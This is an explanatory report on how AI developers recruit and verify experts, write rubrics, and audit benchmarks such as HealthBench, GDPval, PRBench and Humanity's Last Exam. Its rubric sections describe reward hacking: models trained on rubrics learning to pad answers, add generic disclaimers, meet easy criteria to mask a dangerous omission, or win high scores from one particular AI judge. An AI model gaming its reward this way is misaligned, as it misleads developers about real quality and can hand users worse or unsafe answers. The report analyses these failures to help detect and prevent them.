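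Castello Branco replies that a vendor can recruit judges with different styles and specify what they are judging for. Taste Labs works with more than 1,000 design experts, and she says it seeks variety among them. A slide that is excellent for a start-up may be wrong for a finance firm, so a judge should know which will use it. She also wants to attach a description of each judge's tastes to their choices, because the average of two people's favourite styles may please neither of them.

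Specifying the context works well when somebody has the authority to set it. A finance firm can decide how its own slides should look, and the judges then only have to apply its decision. Variety among judges is harder to achieve, because a thousand designers may differ about typefaces and still share the assumptions of their profession. Recruiting by age or nationality may not help much. Blindow suspects that taste depends more on how people think and see themselves than on demographics, but says this is unproven.

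A varied panel helps only if training preserves the differences between its members. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so it would blend the choices of minimalists and maximalists. To avoid this, developers must train the model to use information about each judge or context. They also need to know something about the user, and a person who types "make me a poster" has said nothing about their taste. The chatbot must then either ask or use a default that someone else chose.

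## Having experts write tasks, answers and rubrics

Skilled raters usually apply a standard that someone else wrote, while subject-matter experts often write the standard themselves. They set a realistic problem, answer it, and turn their idea of a good answer into a rubric. A rater's mistake gives the developer one bad label, but a mistake in a rubric distorts the grade of every answer to that problem, and a developer may grade thousands of answers during training.

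### Choosing and verifying experts

A job advertisement for "a doctor" is too broad. A rheumatologist or a pharmacist could write about methotrexate for arthritis, but a licensed surgeon may not have dealt with the drug for years. The right seniority also depends on the problem. A junior accountant who files tax returns every week may know the current forms better than a partner, while the partner is more likely to know which tax risk would make a client abandon a merger.

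Two large projects set different requirements for their experts. For the legal tasks in *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at the vendor Scale AI required a law degree. For the finance tasks, they required a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of office work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked for at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. Their experts had 14 years' experience on average.

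A licence is the easiest of these claims to verify, because many regulators publish a register. The developer should look up the applicant in the register instead of accepting a scanned certificate, and check that the licence is current and covers the right country and specialty. A register entry proves only that somebody with that name has a licence, so the developer must also confirm that the applicant is that person, for example in a video interview.

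Work history takes longer to check. Former employers may confirm only dates and job titles, so an interviewer from the same profession should ask about specific work, such as what the applicant's last transaction involved and what went wrong with it. For academics, Prolific reviews publications and the h-index. Someone with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. A high h-index shows that other researchers use the person's work, but it is weak evidence of practical skill and favours people with long careers.

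### Why a credential is not enough

A licence shows that somebody once met their profession's standard for practising, but writing a task is more like setting an exam, which many good practitioners have never done. They are used to filling gaps from memory, so they may leave out facts a reader needs. A tax lawyer in Ohio might ask whether a client can deduct the cost of a home office without naming the country or saying whether the client is self-employed, because colleagues would already know both. A model could then lose points for an answer that is correct in another country. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective.

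Other experts recognise good work immediately but can't say what makes it good, or they write criteria that only they can apply. Some choose a problem because it is clever, although no client has ever asked about it.

Both projects therefore tested people after checking their credentials. OpenAI's applicants went through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and Scale AI's took an internal qualification test. The most informative test is probably a paid trial where the applicant writes one complete task, with its files, answer and rubric. A second expert tries to solve the problem using only the written materials, and lists any missing facts. The two then separately use the rubric to score the same three model answers. If they often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, the wording needs work. If they agree but the rubric gives the worst answer the highest score,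 its contents are wrong. The trial takes several hours of expensive time, but repairing 50 bad tasks does too.

### Collecting realistic problems and answers

Real work often comes with many documents, some of them irrelevant, unlike exam questions, which contain exactly the facts needed to answer them. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to build tasks from work they had produced. Each task has a request, usually some reference files (up to 38), and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. Experts took seven hours on average to complete a task, and some tasks represented several weeks of work.

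Akyürek and colleagues asked experts for questions that they or their clients would care about, and discouraged theoretical ones. 47% of the legal questions were written from a non-expert's point of view. In about 30% of all tasks, the expert first talked to an AI model for up to ten turns, because clients often explain their situation gradually.

Confidentiality restricts what experts can share. OpenAI excluded tasks that depend on personal information, proprietary software or conversations with colleagues, so GDPval under-represents work that requires knowing the people involved. Its requests also state the whole context, whereas in many jobs workers have to find out what the client wants. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context.

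The expert should write the reference answer before seeing any model's answer, so that a fluent one doesn't influence their idea of a good answer. The reference answer for a medicine dose may be the only correct one, but for a legal memo it is one of several good answers, so the expert should mark which parts are essential and which are only their own style. The expert can also quickly check the rubric by using it to score the reference answer. If the score isn't close to the maximum, there is a mistake in the answer or the rubric.

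### Writing the rubric

Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts unusually explicit rules. Each criterion had to be correct, cover a single point, include all the information needed to apply it, and have a yes-or-no answer on which most readers would agree. Criteria could not overlap, because a model would then lose points twice for one mistake, and together they had to cover everything in a perfect answer. The experts first decided how important each criterion was and then chose a weight:

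- 8 to 10 points for something essential
- 4 to 7 for something that clearly improves the answer
- 1 to 3 for a useful extra

Penalties for errors ran from −1 to −10 in the same way. Most rubrics had between 13 and 22 criteria.

Experts given these rules don't always follow them. One published task is about how a bank can keep enough cash during a market shock. One of its criteria gives 10 points only if an answer lists all four steps in a set, so an answer that lists three gets no more credit than one that lists none. Four separate criteria would have given partial credit.

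The table shows a small invented rubric for the question about methotrexate tablets, with the verdicts on two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the tablets once a week, not every day | +8 | Yes | No |
| Says to call a doctor about a fever or sore throat | +5 | No | Yes |
| Advises limiting alcohol | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions regular blood tests | +3 | No | Yes |
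| Promises pain relief within a few days | −4 | Yes | No |
| Tells the user to take the tablets every day | −10 | No | No |

The positive criteria add up to 20 points. Answer A earns 12 of them but loses 4 because methotrexate usually takes weeks to work. The usual formula divides the result by the positive points available:

score = (points earned − points deducted) / points available = (12 − 4) / 20 = 0.4

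Answer B also earns 12 points and loses none, so it scores 0.6. But it is arguably the more dangerous answer, because it never mentions that the tablets are taken weekly.

The score depends on how the expert phrased the criteria, so 0.4 doesn't mean that the answer is 40% right. If the expert had written the two penalties as positive criteria ("does not promise quick relief" and "does not recommend a daily dose"), 34 points would be available and Answer A would earn 22, for a score of 0.65. To compare models on particular skills, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula, which adjusts for the lowest possible score and gives 0.65 for either phrasing.

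### From a rubric to a training signal

During training, the model typically writes several answers to the same prompt. An AI judge, which takes the place of the reward model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets. As in RLHF, reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of answers that score higher more likely.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that training on maths problems with known answers is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has one criterion and a program can check it. Rubrics extend this kind of training to work such as legal memos. The expert writes the rubric once, and the judge applies it to every new answer. The developer can also see which criteria raised a score, which is difficult with a reward model trained on preference comparisons.

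The scoring formula can affect what the model learns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a standard formula that raises any negative reward to zero. Under the invented rubric, an answer consisting only of "take one tablet every morning" would score −10/20, or −0.5. The formula raises this to 0, the same reward as a blank reply, so training would not favor a blank reply over recommending a potentially fatal dose.

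### Trying tasks on current models

Before accepting a task, the developer should run it several times on models of different strengths. If every model scores close to 1 or close to 0, the task can't separate good answers from bad. It is also useless for training, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce when all of a model's answers score the same. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects medical benchmarks, did a similar check on whole benchmarks. It ran eight models on eight candidates and rejected three because the scores were too close to the maximum and a fourth because it barely distinguished the models.

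Models may score low on a task because the problem is hard or because the expert left out a fact. Akyürek and colleagues put the half of their tasks with the lowest average scores into a "Hard" set. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it may also concentrate the tasks with faulty rubrics. To check for this, an expert should rank a few of the answers without looking at the rubric. If the rubric ranks them very differently, someone needs to find out why before training starts.

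### How a rubric can reward the wrong thing

A vague criterion such as "shows appropriate caution" leaves the judge to decide what counts as caution. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier assessment research which found that graders may interpret such a criterion differently from one another or fall back on their overall impression. If the AI judge used in training tends to give credit for any disclaimer, the model will learn to add disclaimers to everything. A criterion that names the specific warning, such as calling a doctor about a fever, is harder to satisfy with a generic disclaimer.

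In the methotrexate example, every criterion is clear, but Answer B makes up for a critical omission by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that models can learn to do this. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns the group's points only if it meets all of them. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each case, instead gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. Such a threshold wouldn't catch Answer B, which meets three of the four positive criteria. The developer would have to make the weekly schedule a condition for scoring any points.

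Incomplete rubrics are harder to notice, because each criterion may be good. If a rubric rewards 15 facts and has no penalty for padding, a model can score well by mentioning everything that might be relevant. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared medical answers from a model before and after rubric-based training. A panel of three leading AI models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them. The paper suggests that training can worsen qualities the rubric doesn't list, such as factual precision, relevance and brevity. The result shows that a rising rubric score isn't enough evidence of improvement, though it doesn't settle which answers were better for patients, because the judges were AI models and not doctors.

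Developers can watch for some of these problems during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family graded the same answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise much faster than the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to get high scores from that particular judge. But both judges use the same rubric, so comparing their scores can't reveal a missing criterion. The paper's remedy, leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, can't supply one either. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing rubrics before training begins, which makes sense for omissions of this kind. It is also worth having experts compare some answers from before and after training without showing them the rubric.

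Because experts are expensive, developers may want a model to write the rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark on which AI judges became about 27% more accurate when experts' criteria replaced a model's. It also reports that models inflated scores when they used their own rubrics. *GAPS* (2025) instead argues that experts who choose weights by hand seldom explain them, and it generates medical rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. This should work best for conditions with clear guidelines and for typical patients. A model can also draft a rubric for an expert to correct, but in a plausible draft a wrong criterion is easier to notice than a missing one.

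### HealthBench

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries on HealthBench, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and the physicians wrote a separate rubric for each. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 does the grading, and OpenAI later compared its grades with physicians' grades.

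At launch, models' worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages, which matters because a patient usually acts on a single answer. *GAPS* criticises the rubrics for having no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence, so the physician who wrote a rubric may have given a personal habit about as much weight as a well-established treatment.

HealthBench was the benchmark that *InclusionMed* rejected because it barely distinguished the models. OpenAI has since produced HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help. Its scoring adjusts for length, so a model gains less from adding material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives these scores:

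| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI created the benchmark, tested Anthropic's models itself and used one of its own models to grade them, so independent results are useful. *InclusionMed*, which tested ten leading models, also ranked GPT-6 Astra first in all six medical specialties it named. Small differences in scores still deserve caution. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results in the model's safety documentation because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly.

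Rubrics can also show where models are weak. The ten models' median score on HealthBench Professional was 69.1 for communicating with patients but 47.0 for medical calculations. On safety and ethics, scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. All ten did worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. The rubrics may account for part of these differences, since physicians could have been stricter about some subjects than others.

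### GDPval

GDPval uses blind comparisons as its main measure. OpenAI chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector. Experts wrote 1,320 tasks, and each task received at least three human reviews, with an average of five. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

To grade a model, experts from the relevant occupation looked at the request and files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. At an hour each, testing one model would take about 2,000 hours, which explains why OpenAI also built an automated grader.

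Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and the automated grader agreed with experts on 66%. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, 71% would mean a Cohen's kappa of 0.42. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about as often, so professional experience and an hour of study don't remove disagreement about complex work. The blinding was also imperfect, because experts might have recognised some models by their style and Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

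The experts considered appearance as well as correctness. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons and did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its files for errors and poor layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Appearance matters to clients, but a single win rate doesn't distinguish a loss caused by an ugly chart from one caused by a wrong total.

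In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals 70.9% of the time on GDPval, Fortune (2025) reported. That figure is too old to describe current models, and OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version but leaves it out of its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Some researchers also reject the way OpenAI selected the tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that frontier models should be tested in the fields where they will be most valuable, such as chip design and cybersecurity, whatever those fields' share of GDP. The best model scored 12% on their benchmark when they published it in November 2026, so people can still write tasks that current models mostly fail.

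### PRBench

Scale AI's PRBench has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, written by 182 experts, with 19,356 criteria. The tasks cover 114 countries and territories. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and independent experts then accepted 93.9% of the criteria. Since a typical task has 16 or 17 criteria, they disputed about one per task. They were judging criteria that had already been written, so the 93.9% shows little about what the rubrics left out. Scale AI sells this kind of expert work, but it has published the tasks and rubrics for others to inspect.

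An AI judge does the grading. On 101 tasks, it agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa was 0.60 and 0.59, respectively).

When PRBench came out in November 2025, the best scores were 0.51 for finance and 0.50 for law. On the Hard tasks, they were 0.39 and 0.37. A year later, Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reported 55.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 40.2% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Noeri's own system, an open model it had tuned for this kind of task, scored 66.0%. GPT-6.2 Sol's result is lower than the best score on the full benchmark in 2025, so Noeri probably tested under different conditions, and the two years' figures shouldn't be compared directly.

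Noeri sells tuned models. It tested its system on unseen tasks, which rules out simple memorisation. But a model can also learn what PRBench rubrics usually reward, such as listing risks and stating assumptions. Lawyers and financiers could test for this by comparing the system's answers with those of Claude Opus 5.5 without seeing the rubrics.

### JudgmentBench: rubrics and comparisons by the same lawyers

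GDPval asks experts which piece of work is better, while HealthBench and PRBench turn experts' standards into criteria. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on the same legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*. They recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI, which supported the project, supplied the other 40. The 30 tasks and their rubrics came from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. The tasks included drafting questions for a client interview and revising a clause in a contract.

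Yang and colleagues needed to know the answers' order of quality without relying on rubric scores or pairwise comparisons, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers. These differed in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. For each task, a lawyer received one answer of each kind and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, but not both. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

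| | Pairwise comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Put the intended better answer first | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, all lawyers combined | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubrics did and took about 40% as long. The correlation with the intended order runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The comparisons' correlation is much higher than their individual results suggest because it combines about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. A majority of 17 independent lawyers would be right 93% of the time. Adding lawyers wouldn't help the rubrics nearly as much if the criteria don't capture the difference in quality. Two answers of different intended quality received the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the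 time.

However, the intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, and that if length favoured neither side, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for the rubrics, though the figures come from different sets of judgements. Length can also matter to the quality of legal work, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses. Rewriting the weaker answers may also have improved them.

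The findings have other limits. The quality levels were artificial, and an answer counted as "excellent" only because Claude was told to write an excellent one. One experienced lawyer reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 picked the answer meant to be better in only 69 of 100 comparisons between excellent and good answers. All six qualities also rose and fell together. A real memo is more likely to have deep analysis and careless citations, or to be accurate but hard to follow, and a rubric that separates these qualities might then be more useful. Harvey's experts hadn't written the rubrics to detect the differences that the prompts created, so rubrics written for that purpose might have done better. The tasks also cover only the kind of work that large American firms do.

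A developer who only needs to know which of two models writes better memos should probably start by having experts compare the memos, controlling for length. But comparisons don't explain why one memo is better, and each new memo needs another judgement. For training, where an AI judge must grade thousands of answers with a rubric, the developer can test the rubric on a small set of expert comparisons and send it back to its author if it often favours answers the experts rejected.

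## Reviewing expert work that few people can check

A project manager who hires a chemist to write reference answers usually can't tell whether those answers are right. Hiring a second chemist only partly solves the problem, because if the two disagree, the manager doesn't know which to believe.

GPQA, a benchmark that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, shows how wide the gap in knowledge between experts and other skilled people can be. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote difficult questions with four options each. Other experts in the same field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. The writers earned bonuses for questions that non-experts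 got wrong, so the gap is probably narrower in everyday professional work. The experts' own score should also worry managers, because it would have been only 74% even without the clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards.

### Five ways to check an answer

Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems with answers, and an expert needs two hours to solve one problem or half an hour to read its solution.

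| Method | Expert hours | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert solves every problem without seeing the answer | 2,000 | Wrong answers, ambiguous questions | Mistakes that both experts make |
| A second expert reads every solution without knowing who wrote it | 500 | Faulty steps, missing conditions | Plausible steps that the reader accepts too easily |
| A senior expert settles disputes | About 1 per dispute | False alarms from other checks | Errors that nobody disputed |
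| A program tests the answers | Perhaps 1,000 to write the tests, then very few | Wrong arithmetic, code that fails | Anything the tests leave out |
| A second expert solves a random sample of 100 | 200 | The approximate error rate of the whole set | Most individual errors |

Having a second expert solve every problem is thorough, but it flags many correct answers when the problems are hard. Suppose question writers are right 90% of the time on four-option questions and second experts 65% of the time, as in GPQA. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will disagree on about 403 of 1,000 questions. The writer will be right in 315 of these disputes, the second expert in 65, and neither in 23. A developer who discarded every disputed question would therefore remove 88 of the 100 wrong answers but also lose 315 questions with correct answers.

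A senior expert can recover most of the good ones. The expert should see both answers and the reasons for them, without knowing which is the author's, and should be free to reject both. This could add about 400 hours of work for the most expensive people.

Blind review suits work such as legal memos, where two good lawyers would write different documents, so comparing their answers would prove little. But a reviewer tends to follow the writer's reasoning and may not notice a missing consideration. Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing down what they expect a good answer to contain before they read the work.

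Programs are the cheapest way to check anything that a computer can test repeatedly. But a proof checker such as Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement. An expert still has to confirm that the statement means what the author intended.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit estimates how many errors remain in a dataset. Suppose an expert checks 100 randomly chosen items and finds errors in eight. The formula for survey margins gives 8% plus or minus 5.3 points, but it is unreliable when the percentage is small. Wilson's formula is better:

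limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.08, n is 100, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The limits are about 4% and 15%, so a set of 5,000 items could plausibly contain 200 to 750 errors. If the expert checked 400 items and found the same rate, the range would narrow to between 6% and 11%. Finding no errors in 100 items doesn't prove that the set is clean. If 3% of all items were wrong, the expert would have a 5% chance of seeing none (0.97¹⁰⁰).

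The formula assumes that the auditor is always right. Suppose instead that 4% of the items are wrong, and that the auditor catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. In 100 items, the auditor will flag 3.2 wrong ones and 4.8 correct ones on average, which again makes eight. The apparent error rate would be twice the true rate, and 60% of the flags would be false. The author of each flagged item should therefore have a chance to reply, and another expert should decide who is right.

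### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Disagreements of this kind arose over Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its maintainers, the Center for AI Safety and the vendor Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the two organisations published with a consortium of the contributors. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models failed to answer. About 13,000 questions met this requirement and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. But the reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

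Choosing questions that models get wrong also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and models fail on 20% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, traces that benchmark's errors to this method of selection.

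The maintainers made their first corrections soon after the launch. They paid people to report errors until 21 March 2025, and in April they removed the confirmed errors along with questions that a web search could easily answer, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025).

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used both independent experts and one of its own agents. Ríos reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

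The maintainers replied with lower figures. Before the release, they had recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of the questions. The organisers, authors and auditors then discussed every suspected error until they agreed. After two rounds, the maintainers estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the whole public set. The published paper gives a sample size of 200, which makes the plausible range about 11% to 21%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. When the maintainers counted a question as disputed if just one expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

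Much of the gap between the two sides therefore comes from how they counted. The maintainers have a good argument for using several reviewers, since one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. But authors also have a reason to defend their questions, because an accepted question could bring prize money and co-authorship. The maintainers add that some answers come from contributors' own unpublished experiments. Such an answer may be right, but a developer can't distinguish it from a mistake if nobody else can check it.

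A team at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on the benchmark, later tried to repair the whole set. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, answer and explanation separately, while several AI models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then approved 668 questions without changes. For flawed questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. The team revised 1,143 questions this way and could not settle another 689. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers.

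The corrections raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43%. The models stayed in the same order, except that a tie between two of them was broken. In this case, the errors distorted estimates of the models' capability much more than comparisons between them. The experts considered the models' own answers as part of the evidence, so the higher scores aren't independent proof that the corrections are right.

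### An expert's error or a professional difference?

One of the repaired questions was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the target would accept the text if the same model played both roles. The original answer was "less than 100% of the time", because the chips perform the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. They classed the original answer as an error, but an engineer who has run such a system could defend it. The clearest repair would be to state whether the question is about the algorithm or the hardware.

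An expert can also score the same work differently at different times. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the others moved by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may be based on very few scores. A one-point change is small, but it matters if a developer plans to train a model to match each score exactly.

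Lin and colleagues tried to do this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In one method, they edited a few of the model's parameters using examples of an expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one, and made no difference for the other. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may also have been rationalising earlier decisions.

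The study gives developers a reason to test whether an expert's written rules predict the expert's own judgements. It is weaker evidence about how well current models can learn from experts, because the edited model may have had a systematic fault. It matched the experts' innovativeness scores only 4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing on any ordinary rating scale.

A manager with no knowledge of the field can still learn a good deal about a disagreement by asking the right questions:

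- Which fact, source or step does your answer depend on?
- Under what conditions would the other answer be right?
- Could a competent colleague have given either answer?

The last question should go to experts who don't know who gave which answer. Suppose two rheumatologists recommend different starting doses of methotrexate, 7.5 mg and 15 mg a week. Each can probably describe patients who would suit the other dose, and their colleagues would recognise both as normal practice. The developer should keep both answers, or add details about the patient that decide between them. If one rheumatologist had written "daily" instead of "weekly", the prescribing information would show the error, and that rheumatologist would almost certainly withdraw the answer. English courts use a similar test for medical negligence, asking whether a responsible body of doctors would support what the doctor did and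 whether their reasons are logical.

Statistics alone can't distinguish errors from differences in judgment. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) asked six medical experts to mark AI answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect. All six marked the same 15 control items, and the researchers removed one expert whose verdicts differed from the others'. The remaining five agreed almost perfectly on the control items (kappa was 0.92), partly because the researchers had removed the person who disagreed. An expert who disagrees with the rest may be careless or may be the only one who has noticed a problem, so a developer should read their reasons before discarding their work.

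### AI critiques of expert work

Checking a specific objection is usually easier than finding a mistake in a long answer. A tax lawyer may miss a wrong date in a 20-page memo, but can check it in a minute once somebody points it out. An AI model can supply such objections at low cost.

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code, as McAleese and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just found it, so the researchers knew what a good critique of that code should mention. They then trained the model with contractors' ratings of its critiques, much as developers train chatbots.

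On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but false objections remain a problem for anyone who uses a model to review a large dataset.

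Suppose 80 of 1,000 expert answers contain an error, and a critic flags 90% of these but also 15% of the sound answers. It will flag 72 faulty answers and 138 sound ones, so an expert can concentrate on 210 answers instead of 1,000. A developer who rejected every flagged answer would lose almost two sound answers for each faulty one removed. The developer should also audit some of the other 790 answers, because eight of them contain errors that the critic missed. Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the critique, so that it can't sway their first judgement.

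Later studies show what an AI reviewer may miss. Lasik and colleagues compared their experts' verdicts with those of an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found agreement with a kappa of 0.65. The judge accepted 36% of the answers and the experts accepted 30%. A senior physician studied 74 of the disagreements and found that the judge relied more on similarity to the reference answer. It often missed errors in additional material, such as a misused medical term in an answer that otherwise matched the reference. In other cases, the answer addressed a reasonable interpretation of the question that the exam writers had not intended.

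Using several models doesn't remove the need for an independent check. In an experiment with now outdated models, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had three models label specialist texts and discuss their differences. Discussion made the labels more accurate, and by the last round the models agreed almost perfectly on all five datasets. But on one of the legal datasets, each of the four standard models had been right less than half the time when working alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom changed its label, whether it was right or wrong. A developer who saw only the final agreement would have greatly overestimated the labels' accuracy.

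Low model confidence may also help an auditor choose which questions to check beyond the random sample. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements in HLE, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by between 2 and 11 percentage points, though this difference is too small to identify individual faulty questions.

### When the model is better than the expert

All these methods become harder to use when the model knows more than its reviewer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared physicians with MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored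 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The reference materials make this a fairer comparison than Microsoft's 2025 version, in which physicians could not use search engines or textbooks, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In the newer study, physicians without such materials were right 22% of the time (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*), so the materials closed about a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the system. 박 also notes that hospitals normally give cases this difficult to specialists or teams, who weren't part of the comparison. The simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft is now studying the system with real patients at a Boston hospital.

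Even with these limits, the result shows why a developer shouldn't use one generalist's diagnosis as the reference answer for such cases. If the physician and the system make errors independently, they will give different diagnoses in about 70% of the hard cases, and the system will be right in about three-quarters of those. That proportion is almost the same if the system solves every case the physician solves. When the two disagree, training on the physician's diagnoses would therefore usually penalise the system for a correct answer.

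The researchers could score both sides because the published cases included a diagnosis to compare with. Other fields offer similar evidence, such as a laboratory result or a computer-checked proof, though it may take months to arrive. Where no such evidence exists, a developer can use answers with planted errors as gold items. If reviewers miss most of these errors, their approval of other answers is weak evidence that those answers are correct. Dividing a long answer into claims that different specialists can check may also help, although they could still miss a mistake in how the claims fit together.

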